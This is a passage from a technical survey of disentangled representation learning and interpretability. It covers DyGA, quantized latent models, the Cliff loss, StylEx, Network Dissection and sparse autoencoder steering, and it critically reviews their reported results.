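*D* is the number of dimensions, 32 in their model. In one dimension, with a mean of 2, the formula gives:

| Code before | Fraction of the way moved | Code after |
|---|---|---|
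| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.507 |
| 1.0 | 3.7% | 1.037 |
| 1.9 | 9.5% | 1.909 |
| 3.0 | 7.2% | 2.928 |

No code moves more than a tenth of the way to the mean, and codes far from the mean move by a smaller fraction. Jun and colleagues chose a gentle shift because codes near a boundary are sensitive. They warn that moving such codes all the way to one of the means could make the diffusion network behave as if it had no code.

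The method is meant to clear the space around boundaries, but its formula divides by the code itself, so how far a code moves depends on where zero lies. The codes 1.0 and 3.0 are equally far from a mean of 2.0, but 3.0 moves almost twice as far. With centres at −1 and +1, the boundary is at zero, and a code of 0.2 moves only to 0.2015. If we add 10 to the code and both centres, the code becomes 10.2 and moves to 10.274, a shift about fifty times as large. In 32 dimensions, one number near zero can nearly stop the whole vector from moving. If that number is 0.01 and its mean is 1, the vector moves less than half a per cent of the way to the mean, even if the other 31 numbers closely match their means.

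The shift also can't correct a code on the wrong side of the boundary. If a blue object's code lies in the red cluster, the shift moves it toward the red mean. In the two-curve example with σ = 1, 15.9 per cent of the codes are on the wrong side both before and after the shift. Any improvement has to come from training the encoder. The diffusion network presumably predicts noise less well when it is given a red-looking code for a blue object, and training then corrects the encoder.

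The pseudocode in the supplement by Jun and colleagues adds random noise to the choice of cluster. If a code has probability 1 of belonging to the first of two clusters, the printed formula would still move it toward the second 27 per cent of the time. The formula may be meant to use the logarithms of the probabilities, as this technique usually does. In that case, only codes near a boundary would often move toward the mean of the less likely cluster.

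### Skip Dropout

Jun and colleagues' second method, Skip Dropout, aims to make the diffusion network rely more on the encoder. The network is a *U-Net*, which shrinks the noisy image to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again. Skip connections copy detail from the shrinking half straight to the enlarging half, so much of the picture can reach the output without the code. During training, Skip Dropout sets a random 20 per cent of the channels in these connections to zero, but only at resolutions where the code doesn't enter through cross-attention.

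*Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* supports the idea that skip connections act as a shortcut. In a small diffusion model, some training runs reconstructed inputs well early but separated the factors poorly. Their attention maps were diffuse, while the maps in the better runs lined up with the true factors. Removing the skip connections or applying Skip Dropout improved disentanglement but made reconstruction substantially worse. The paper therefore replaces the connections with adjustable gates that start almost closed.

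### Results for DyGA and Skip Dropout

The largest gain is on the CelebA photographs, where Jun and colleagues report a total AUROC difference (TAD) of 0.954, against 0.638 for EncDiff. AUROC measures how well a unit detects a label, as the chance that the unit gives a higher value to a random image with the label than to a random image without it. For each label that some unit detects well, TAD subtracts the second-best unit's AUROC from the best unit's, and adds up the differences. Because the score is a sum over several labels, 0.954 does not mean that the units are 95 per cent of the way to perfect.

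Unlike the disentanglement score, TAD responds to overlap within a unit. In the two-curve example, the AUROC for red rises from 0.921 to 0.998 when σ falls from 1 to 0.5. The CelebA result may therefore reflect sharper boundaries, but TAD also rises when a second unit stops duplicating a label, and the total doesn't distinguish the two causes. Image quality also improved. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, fell from 14.8 to 12.0.

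The results on synthetic images are mixed:

| Dataset | FactorVAE score: EncDiff | FactorVAE score: DyGA and Skip Dropout | Disentanglement: EncDiff | Disentanglement: DyGA and Skip Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | 0.773 | 0.941 | 0.279 | 0.414 |
| Shapes3D | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.969 | 0.938 |
| MPI3D | 0.872 | 0.930 | 0.685 | 0.627 |

The FactorVAE score and disentanglement both improve on Cars3D. On MPI3D, the FactorVAE score rises while disentanglement falls. Disentanglement also falls on Shapes3D, where the FactorVAE score had almost no room to rise. The FactorVAE score depends only on which unit varies least when a factor is fixed, so it can improve even if units carry more information about other factors.

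Jun and colleagues also added the parts one at a time to their own base model on MPI3D:

| Model | FactorVAE score | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.856 | 0.586 |
| With DyGA | 0.880 | 0.626 |
| With Skip Dropout, 10% | 0.852 | 0.598 |
| With Skip Dropout, 20% | 0.863 | 0.615 |
| With Skip Dropout, 30% | 0.855 | 0.603 |
| With 10% dropout on the U-Net's main path instead | 0.798 | 0.610 |
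| With DyGA and Skip Dropout, 20% | 0.930 | 0.627 |

DyGA raises both the FactorVAE score and the disentanglement score. Adding Skip Dropout to DyGA raises the FactorVAE score considerably but barely changes disentanglement. Dropout on the main path was expected to do harm because that path carries the code's influence. It lowered the FactorVAE score but raised disentanglement about as much as Skip Dropout did, so the benefit of Skip Dropout may come partly from dropout in general.

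The base model scores 0.586 for disentanglement, while Yang and colleagues reported 0.685 for EncDiff, a similar model. Adding DyGA and Skip Dropout closed less than half of that gap. The two methods might improve EncDiff by a similar amount, but the comparison doesn't test this because the published EncDiff score comes from a different implementation.

The reported spreads are also surprisingly small. The base model's disentanglement score has a standard deviation of 0.002 on MPI3D, compared with 0.044 for EncDiff. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* found a standard deviation of 0.099 over ten runs of EncDiff's design on Shapes3D. DyGA can't be the reason for the small spread, because the base model doesn't use it. The small figures may come from scoring one trained model repeatedly, not from separate training runs. If so, a difference of 0.04 between two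 models could easily be due to the seed. In the same ten-run comparison, weighting the loss differently across noise levels raised the average from 0.828 to 0.932, although this change was not meant to separate attributes.

When Jun and colleagues added both methods to DisDiff, an earlier diffusion model, all four scores rose by 0.013 to 0.031 on Shapes3D and MPI3D. Most of these gains are smaller than the spread between runs.

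Testing how well a classifier learns from few examples bears more directly on attribute boundaries. Jun and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the factors from the codes, using either 100 or 10,000 examples. On Shapes3D, accuracy with 100 examples was 86 per cent of accuracy with 10,000, compared with 77 per cent for EncDiff. On MPI3D, the figures were 76 and 70 per cent. Higher ratios would be expected if the attributes formed tighter groups, since a few examples are then enough to place a threshold between them. But the ratio would also rise if the accuracy with 10,000 examples were lower, so the accuracies themselves would be better evidence.

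### Does a more informative unit depend less on other factors?

Jun and colleagues argue that clear boundaries also help to separate the factors from one another. In their view, a unit with high mutual information with one factor naturally becomes less dependent on the rest. That is true if the unit has little room. For two independent factors $v_1$ and $v_2$, and a unit *z* with a limited number of values,

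$$I(z;v_1)+I(z;v_2)\;\le\; I(z;v_1,v_2)\;\le\; H(z)$$

where *H(z)* is the unit's entropy. A unit with ten values can hold at most 3.32 bits. If it records the ten hues of Shapes3D exactly, it has used all of them and can't carry anything about size.

A continuous unit has no such limit. Like the earlier 80-valued unit for colour and size, it could hold as much information about colour as any unit can and still depend fully on size. DyGA shrinks the differences within a cluster by only about a tenth, which leaves plenty of room for a second factor. When factors are correlated, the opposite of the claim can even be true. For example, a unit that tracks age more accurately in photographs of faces will usually predict grey hair better too.

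The ablation gives the claim some support, because adding DyGA to the base model raised disentanglement from 0.586 to 0.626. The supplement also reports a less encouraging result on InfoM, a score that Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*. InfoM measures what share of each unit's information about the factors concerns its main factor, averages this share over the units, and rescales the average so that an even spread across factors gives 0. With DyGA and Skip Dropout, InfoM on Shapes3D is 0.569, which corresponds to an average share of 64 per cent. On average, then, more than a third of a unit's information concerns other factors. InfoM gives every active unit equal weight, so a few weak units can pull it down, and the supplement has no InfoM figure for the base model. Still, the high FactorVAE score doesn't mean that each unit carries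 information about only one factor.

### A fixed set of values per unit

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues limit the room in each unit directly. Their *quantized-latent autoencoder*, QLAE, allows each unit only ten values. The encoder first produces an ordinary number for the unit, the system replaces it with the nearest allowed value, and the decoder receives only that value:

$$z_j=\arg\min_{v\in V_j}\big|e_j(x)-v\big|$$

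Here $e_j(x)$ is the encoder's output for unit *j*, and $V_j$ is that unit's own *codebook*, a list of ten values learned along with the networks. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training passes the decoder's gradient back to the encoder as if no rounding had taken place. Two small penalties keep the encoder's outputs and the codebook values close together.

QLAE also uses an unusually strong *weight decay*, a penalty on large network weights that favours simple functions. Each unit can take only ten values, so the encoder has to represent the images by combining the same few values in many ways. Decoding is simplest when each value means the same thing in every combination, and Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues hope the penalty will encourage this.

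QLAE averaged 0.59 for disentanglement over four datasets, compared with 0.37 for the β-VAE and 0.12 for a plain autoencoder. Without the strong weight decay, its average fell to 0.49. On Shapes3D, QLAE's InfoM was 0.95, so a unit's main factor accounted for about 96 per cent of its information about the factors. This fits the argument about limited room, but Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues say that, beyond such intuitions, they do not understand why the method works as well as it does.

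A unit with ten separate values and nothing between them can still lack clean attribute boundaries. Red and blue objects may share one of the values, which makes that value ambiguous however far it is from its neighbours.

Ten values also suit some factors better than others. Shapes3D, for example, has four shapes but fifteen camera angles. Baykal, Kandemir and Unal (2024) object in *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* that a codebook large enough for the factor with the most values has redundant entries for all the others. Their model shares one codebook across all the units, so that different factors can use different parts of it, and adds a penalty on total correlation. Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues had also tried a shared codebook, without that penalty. It did slightly better than separate codebooks on Shapes3D (0.83 against 0.81) but worse on average (0.52 against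 0.59). QLAE can represent factors with up to 40 values by spreading them over several units, but this lowers completeness, and a person would have to read those units together.

*Tripod* (Hsu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) combines quantization with two penalties. Each latent unit takes one of 12 evenly spaced values from −1 to +1, which stay fixed throughout training. An encoder output of 0.17 rounds to 0.09, while one of 0.20 rounds to 0.27, because the boundary between those two values is at 0.18. The encoder can't move this boundary, so it has to learn which images to place on either side.

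The first penalty discourages dependence between units. The second discourages interactions between them in the decoder: if the effect of the size unit on the picture changes with the value of the position unit, the penalty rises. Disentanglement averaged over four datasets shows what each part contributes:

| Model | Disentanglement |
|---|---|
| Tripod | 0.64 |
| Without the penalty on dependence | 0.60 |
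| Without the penalty on interactions | 0.56 |
| With 144 values per unit instead of 12 | 0.51 |
| QLAE | 0.55 |

Allowing each unit more values did the most damage. A unit with 144 values can hold 7.2 bits, enough to encode every combination of ten colours and eight sizes, whereas a unit with 12 values can hold only 3.6 bits. Small factors can still share a 12-value unit, which could encode every combination of four shapes and a second factor with three values. For each run of every model in this comparison, the researchers reported results from the stage of training with the highest InfoM. Computing InfoM requires labels, so a user without them can expect somewhat worse results.

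When Jun and colleagues replaced DyGA with the same kind of fixed grid in a diffusion model, using 8 × 5 × 5 levels on MPI3D, disentanglement fell from 0.627 to 0.384. They saw similar drops with other settings and concluded that a fixed number of values may not suit diffusion models. Another possible reason is that a diffusion network, unlike the decoder in QLAE or Tripod, can rely on the noisy image instead when the code is too coarse to be useful.

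### Recovering cells from jumps in density

Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem concerns the exact values of factors. In *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors*, Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) seek only the interval that each value falls in. With thresholds at 0.5 and 2.0, for example, a factor's values are simply low, middle or high. Barin-Pacela and colleagues prove that images alone can determine these intervals, even when the factors are correlated, provided that the density of the factors has suitable jumps.

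An *independent discontinuity* is a value of one factor at which the density jumps whatever the other factors are. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the example of how people and objects are tilted. Most things either stand or lie, and few lean at 45 degrees, so the density of the angle changes sharply in between. The change occurs at the same angles against any background. With two factors, such jumps appear as horizontal and vertical lines that form a grid. The argument then runs as follows:

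1. *Jumps survive distortion.* The images are a smooth, invertible transformation of the factors, and a smooth encoder transforms the images into codes. Together, these give a map *h* from factors to codes. It changes the density by the amount of local stretching:

$$p_{\text{code}}(h(z))=\frac{p_{\text{factor}}(z)}{|\det J_h(z)|}$$

The map $h$ stretches area by a factor of $|\det J_h(z)|$, which varies smoothly, so a jump in density remains after mapping, although the line where it occurs may now be curved. For example, if the density drops from 0.3 to 0.1 across a line and the map doubles the area there, the density of the codes drops from 0.15 to 0.05.

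2. *The encoder straightens the grid.* Suppose training finds an encoder for which all the jumps again lie on horizontal and vertical lines. The combined map then takes the original grid to the new one.

3. *The lines keep their relations.* A smooth, invertible map can't tear a line or merge two of them. Lines that crossed before still cross, and lines that didn't still don't. All the thresholds of one factor therefore end up on the same axis, in their original order or exactly reversed.

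4. *The cells match.* Every example in one cell of the original grid lands in the corresponding cell of the new grid.

For the third step, the grid also needs a "backbone", a set of lines, one for each factor, that all meet at a point. Each backbone line must cross every line belonging to the other factors. This excludes grids whose lines are too short to tell which factor they belong to.

The result is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the theorem's rotated code would have slanted jumps, which a researcher could in principle detect. Within a cell, however, a unit may still depend on other factors. The theory could guarantee that a unit distinguishes "red" from "blue" even if its exact value shifts with the object's size. Such a unit would have reliable attribute boundaries but fail a strict test of disentanglement.

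The theory's assumptions are demanding. Every factor needs at least one jump in density, and all the jumps must line up with the factors. If the typical cut-off in weight varied with height, the line would slant. The factors must also be continuous, and their possible combinations must form one connected region. A true gap, with no examples between two attributes, can break this condition. The theory therefore covers steep drops to a low density better than complete separation, which someone choosing a colour would prefer. Under the theory, a jump also need not coincide with a named attribute. If a photo collection excluded children, the density of age would jump at 18 because of how someone collected the photos.

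Barin-Pacela and colleagues found a grid of sharp changes in astronomical data on the brightness of stars and the radius of their planets. This suggests the assumption of such a grid can be roughly true of quantities people already use. However, the proof requires actual jumps, and any finite dataset shows only steep slopes.

### The Cliff method

In *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (November 2025), Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) turn the theory into a training loss called Cliff. A "cliff" is a steep slope in the estimated density of a unit's codes. The method rescales each unit to mean 0 and variance 1, and estimates its density by replacing every code with a narrow bell curve. The loss has three terms:

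$$L = a\,L_{\text{steep}} + b\,L_{\text{indep}} + c\,L_{\text{even}}$$

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each term counts.

The first term encourages each unit to have a few steep cliffs in its density. It takes the steepness of the density at every value, scales it to sum to 1, and penalises its entropy. Steepness spread evenly over a range of length 4 has an entropy of 1.39, while steepness spread evenly over a range of 0.5 has an entropy of −0.69. The term also favours cliffs that line up with the axes, because a slanted cliff looks blurred in the density of a single unit.

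The second term compares pairs of units. It locates one unit's cliffs at several values of the other and penalises any difference in their positions across those values, which encourages the independence that the theory requires. The third term pulls each unit toward a uniform distribution between −√3 and +√3, which has variance 1. Without it, the first term could drive all the codes into a single spike.

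Barin Pacela and colleagues added this loss to a β-VAE and trained it on Shapes3D. The disentanglement scores below are out of 100:

| Method | Disentanglement | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 80.3 | 2.6 |
| Hausdorff Factorized Support | 70.6 | 4.8 |
| β-VAE | 69.7 | 3.5 |

Hausdorff Factorized Support encourages codes in which every combination of unit values can occur. Cliff outperforms this method by 1.8 standard errors of the difference, which could be due to chance, and outperforms the β-VAE by 2.4 standard errors.

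The choice of settings also favoured Cliff, whose initial search covered up to 450 combinations, some of which the researchers dropped early, compared with 6 for the β-VAE and 18 for Hausdorff Factorized Support. The researchers ran each combination with ten random seeds, chose the combination whose best single seed had the highest disentanglement score, and reported the average for that combination. This selection required labels, and judging a combination by its best run favours settings whose results vary more between seeds.

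Two other experiments used data that met the theory's assumption. On artificial points, Cliff reached a mean correlation coefficient of 94.1 out of 100, against 91.6 for a method based on the same idea as Hausdorff Factorized Support. The first loss term had a weight of zero there, so the result doesn't test that term. On images of two coloured balls, where the hidden factors were the balls' coordinates, Cliff scored 71.1 and the other method 60.5. A score of 71 is well short of recovering the coordinates, but the theory doesn't guarantee exact recovery. Counting how often the recovered cells matched the true ones would be a more direct test than correlation or disentanglement scores.

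Shapes3D scores are hard to compare across papers. Cliff's 80.3 looks close to the scores of QLAE (0.81) and Tripod (0.80), and well below the 0.938 for DyGA and Skip Dropout. But the β-TCVAE, an older model, scores 0.42 in *From Core to Detail* (2026), 0.46 in the QLAE paper, 0.61 in Jun and colleagues' comparison and 0.64 in the Tripod paper. The networks, settings and predictors evidently affect the scores as much as the choice between many of the methods does.

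### Boundaries imposed by training and boundaries found in the data

A boundary between standing and lying people would reflect a real difference in posture, so different models should place it between the same images. When training creates a boundary in evenly spread values, its position is a convention, and a second training run could put it somewhere else. Such a boundary may still be useful for generating images.

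QLAE and Tripod impose boundaries by fixing the number of values each latent can take in advance, so the encoder has to divide even a continuous factor among them. DyGA both detects boundaries and imposes them. Each round, it detects clusters in the codes and pulls the codes toward them, and the encoder adapts to that pull before the next round. This could reinforce a cluster that formed by chance early in training.

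Cliff comes closest to finding boundaries, since no smooth and invertible encoder can create a true jump in density where the data have none. But it can create a steep slope, which can't be distinguished from a jump by an estimate from a finite sample. Suppose brightness *x* is spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the encoder outputs tanh(3*x*), a smooth S-shaped function. The codes near 0.9 are then about five times as dense as those near 0. The first term of Cliff's loss rewards such slopes, while the third pushes the codes back toward an even spread. The balance between them depends on weights that the researchers choose.

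Jun and colleagues acknowledge that DyGA is limited with continuous attributes because the number of clusters must be whole, but they say discrete values can approximate continuous ones. With eight equal clusters, a unit for ages from 20 to 60 would have five-year bands, and the boundary at 35 would be arbitrary. DyGA's small shift would keep the faces within a band in order of age if the encoder had already ordered them, so a user could still choose another cut-off. A quantized unit gives all the faces in a band the same value, which loses their order unless another unit records it.

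Images in which a factor varies evenly by design, such as rendered scenes with random brightness, would be a useful control. If a method separates these scenes into brightness clusters, training must have created the clusters. For real photographs, one could train several models and check whether they place boundaries between the same pictures.

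## Explaining a trained model through disentangled units

Researchers also use units to explain models, for example why a classifier labelled a leaf as sick, or what a language model represents when it processes a sentence. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the model computes. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful, because people judge plausibility by what they expect a model to use.

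Researchers can get the units in three ways. Some models have a disentangled code of their own, which a person can read directly. For a classifier without such a code, researchers can train a generator and search for changes to its units that reverse the classifier's decision. They can also fit a new set of features to a trained model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally for each input.

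### Reading a model's own units

When a model generates pictures from a disentangled code, an explanation based on the code's units describes that model's encoder and generator. The explanation is unfaithful if a unit's name leaves out something the model uses. For example, a unit named "size" may also carry information about position, which is called concept leakage, and a classifier that takes the unit as input may be relying on position. The model may also ignore a unit, as a diffusion network can when the noisy image already shows what the unit encodes, in which case the unit describes the picture correctly but doesn't help produce it.

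Disentangled units do not explain other models, even ones trained on the same images. They might show that grey hair accompanies the label "old" in a set of photographs, but finding out whether an age classifier trained on those photographs uses hair colour requires changing the hair colour and running the classifier again.

### Finding what reverses a classifier's decision

In *Explaining in Style* (2021), researchers at Google automated this procedure with a system called StylEx. It produces *counterfactual explanations*, which describe how an input would have to differ for the classifier's output to change. StylEx looks for visible changes to one attribute at a time. A picture of another animal would be a poor explanation of why a classifier chose "cat", because everything in it is different. An adversarial example would also be a poor explanation, because it reverses the decision through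 changes too small to see.

Its generator is StyleGAN2, which has a large set of internal units, called StyleSpace, that often control single attributes. Ordinary training takes no account of the classifier, so the generator may never learn to draw the details on which the classifier depends. StylEx therefore gives the generator the classifier's output along with the code, and trains an encoder so that it can reproduce real images. It also adds a loss that compares the classifier's output *C* for an image *x* and for its reproduction *x'*:

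$$L_{\text{cls}} = D_{KL}\big(C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big)$$

If the reproduction of a diseased retina lost the signs of disease, the classifier's output would change and the loss would rise. After training, a search finds the units that matter to the classifier:

1. Take images that the classifier does not assign to the target class, such as "dog".
2. In each image, move every unit up and down in turn, and record how much the score for the target class changes.
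3. Average the changes over the images, and discard any unit that raises the score in both directions.
4. Keep the unit and direction with the largest average effect, and set aside the images whose scores it raised by more than a threshold.
5. Repeat with the remaining images.

The researchers then measured how often changing up to ten of these units reversed the classifier's decision, using 1,000 images for each classifier:

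| Classifier | Generator trained without the classifier | Generator trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

Including the classifier in training made almost no difference for faces, but it was essential for retinas, because the generator trained without the classifier produced only healthy eyes. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that ten changes were rarely enough to reverse the decision, but 40 changes reversed it for 94 per cent of images.

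People could usually recognise the units. In a user study, participants watched animations of two units and tried to match one to an earlier example. They were right 92 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 65 to 91 per cent for units chosen by an earlier method. When other participants described the top unit for perceived age in one to four words, all used the word "glasses".

*Explaining in Style* stresses that its explanations describe what a classifier has learned, not the true label. For example, putting on glasses changes the age classifier's output, although it doesn't change a person's age. An explanation may therefore be right about the classifier even when it is wrong about the world, which makes the method useful for finding biases.

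The explanation can still be unfaithful to the classifier. The search covers only images the generator can produce, so it will miss a fine texture that the generator cannot reproduce. Reversing the decision also shows only that the change was sufficient to alter it, and the classifier may have based its original decision on something else.

A unit may also change more in the image than people notice. Viewers see glasses appear, but the classifier may respond to a slight change in the skin. Training with the classifier could make this more likely, because the added loss rewards any pattern that reproduces the classifier's output, even one people can't see. The user study couldn't detect these patterns because it tested only what participants saw. A better check would be to add glasses another way, such as by photographing the same people with and without them, and see whether the classifier's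 output changes by a similar amount.

### Matching a network's units to labelled concepts

StylEx's units belong to the generator, so they show how the classifier behaves but not how it works inside. An earlier method, Network Dissection, examines a classifier's own units. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) combines several image collections into one dataset with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept.

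In the networks they studied, each unit produces a map of how strongly it responds at each position in the image. Network Dissection sets a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions across the whole collection. It then measures the overlap between the region *M* above the threshold and the region *L* labelled with a concept:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M\cap L|}{|M\cup L|}$$

A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if this score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of 1,000 pixels each reach it if they share 77 pixels. For the last such layer of a scene-recognition network, human raters approved the automatic labels in 71 per cent of votes, compared with 91 per cent for descriptions written by people. For the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent.

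Network Dissection can name a unit only if the unit's concept is on the method's list. Because of the threshold, the name applies only to the strongest 0.5 per cent of the unit's values and leaves the rest unexplained. A good match also does not show that the network uses the unit for anything.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the network's own axes are easier to interpret than others. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer, like the rotation of size and brightness described earlier. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, so ordinary training had favoured readable axes in this case, even though it was not designed to. If the next layer undoes the rotation, the network's decisions stay exactly the same. When the researchers instead retrained the later layers, accuracy was 51.7 per cent with the rotation and 51.9 per cent without it.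 A network's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether people can read its individual units.

### More features than dimensions

Many units in trained networks respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions.

Three features can share a plane, for example, if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength 1, the projections onto the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero recovers the feature exactly. If the first two are active together, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both appear at half strength. If all three are active, they cancel out. The arrangement works only when few features are active at once.

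A *sparse autoencoder* tries to recover such features from a finished model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic was selling at the time. Their autoencoder turns a vector of activations *x* into feature activations $f_i$ and then rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat x = b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

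ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $d_i$ is the direction that feature *i* adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

where the first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises activity. This preference for few active features is the method's inductive bias.

Classical disentanglement assumes a small number of factors that each have a value in every image. For example, every object in Shapes3D has a colour and a size. A language model, however, has to represent an enormous number of concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given sentence. A sparse feature is therefore either absent or present to some degree, which makes it more like an attribute than a factor.

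Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on a layer halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token (a word or part of a word), or less than one in 100,000 in the largest autoencoder. About 65 per cent of that autoencoder's features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The features were mostly new directions rather than copies of the model's own neurons. In a sample of features from the smallest autoencoder, 82 per cent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers.

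An explanation based on these features describes the activations of one layer. It may be unfaithful because the researchers fit the features after training, and the model never computes with them. The reconstructions captured at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so the explanation omits up to 35 per cent. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they lack rigorous ways to test whether the features capture the model's computations.

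### What a weak activation means

A feature is active where $w_i\cdot x+b_i$ exceeds zero, so its boundary is a hyperplane. A concept activation vector also has a hyperplane as its boundary, but finding it requires examples with and without the concept. The autoencoder needs no such examples, because training places the boundary where it helps reconstruct the activations from few features. If people then name the feature after a concept, this hyperplane serves as the attribute boundary.

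Templeton and colleagues tested that boundary for four features with simple interpretations, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 passages per feature from 0, if the feature's name was unrelated to the passage, to 3, if it fitted the highlighted text cleanly. The names fitted strong activations very well and weak ones less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A feature for transport infrastructure was weakly active on assembly instructions about which holes to put parts through.

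They suggest several reasons. Weak activation may represent low confidence that a concept is present, or a related but less central example of it. The autoencoder may have separated the features imperfectly, or features that are not quite perpendicular may interfere with one another, as in the plane above. The name may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only in borderline cases.

If a feature's weak activations represent a related concept, its boundary is graded and the low values are informative, but if they come from interference, they are noise. Templeton and colleagues report that setting low activations to zero can make features more specific without making reconstruction much worse, which suggests that at least some weak activations carry little information.

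With a higher threshold, however, the feature may miss passages that do concern the concept. The ratings cannot measure how often this happens because they include only passages on which the feature was active. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure how reliably a feature responds to its concept. As a basic check, they confirmed that the bridge feature was strongly active on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

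A concept may also need more than one boundary. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats a concept as present only where several features are active together. With ReLU features, that region is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex. On image and text data, combining features sometimes helped because each boundary excluded some unrelated examples. In very sparse autoencoders, combining features usually hurt because different features covered different parts of the concept and few examples activated all of them. Autoencoders with more active features generally needed larger combinations (rank correlation 0.76 to 0.82).

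### Would random features pass the same tests?

A sparse autoencoder will produce features whether or not the model has any that match them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on artificial activations whose true features were known. These features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. The autoencoders had the correct number of features and the correct target for how many should be active.

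When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four autoencoder designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them very common. The fourth, called Top-K because it keeps only the *k* strongest features for each input, recovered 43 per cent. When all the features were equally common, Top-K recovered 99.9 per cent. Another design recovered only 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about two thirds of the variance. Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, just as it is for a VAE.

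For real language models nobody knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some parts stayed random or close to random:

| Test | Ordinary autoencoders | Partly random versions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
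| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The small differences are a serious problem for the tests, but they don't show that the ordinary features are random. For reconstruction and interpretability, the version that came closest could adjust each feature direction as long as its cosine with the random starting direction stayed at or above 0.8. A direction at that limit has a learned component of length 0.6. Two random directions in the main model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so training had considerable influence on these "random" features.

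Near-random features scored surprisingly well, given that a random rotation removed most of the detectors in Network Dissection. Differences in scoring may partly explain this. Network Dissection uses only names from a fixed list, whereas a language model that writes its own description can find a theme in many collections of text.

### Steering one concept without moving the others

A more direct test of faithfulness is to change a feature, which researchers call *steering*, and observe the output. When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum value, the model described itself as the bridge. Another feature activated on errors in code. Setting it to three times its maximum made the model report an error in correct code, while setting it to a large negative value made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the error.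 The researchers had named these features only from the text that activated them, so the results support the names. But the examples do not show whether steering also has other effects.

Mueller and colleagues tested this with several concepts at once. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labeled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The event was explained in the recent report" is passive, past, neutral and news. The four concepts are factors, and their eleven values are attributes. They could also make two values occur together, such as science and positive sentiment, to test whether the features would still separate them.

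The study used two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, with about 70 million and 2 billion parameters. Most features responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over about ten features. The fact that a concept such as domain has several values does not fully explain this spread, because the predictors had to detect one value at a time. For ReLU autoencoders, the predictors' accuracy was still rising at 50 features. Supervised linear classifiers identified the concepts better than any of the autoencoders unless the correlation between two concepts was above 0.9.

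Because disentanglement was high, Mueller and colleagues expected that steering a feature would rarely affect unrelated concepts. For each value, they chose the feature whose activation had the highest correlation with it and set that feature to five times its maximum. Another classifier, trained on the model's final layer, measured the change in the log-odds of all eleven values. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change in value *j* when someone steers the feature for value *i*, the *selectivity* of that feature is

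$$\frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j}|\Delta_{ij}|}$$

where the sum covers only the values of other concepts. A selectivity of 1 means that the intended change is as large as all the unrelated changes together. A companion score, *independence*, fixes the value and compares the effect of its own feature with the effects of features for other concepts. The table gives averages, with the best single result in brackets, for training data in which the correlation between the two chosen values was 0.1. Sparse shift autoencoders learn from the differences between pairs of sentences.

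| Model | Autoencoder | Independence | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | ReLU | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) |
| | Top-K | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) |
| | Sparse shift | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
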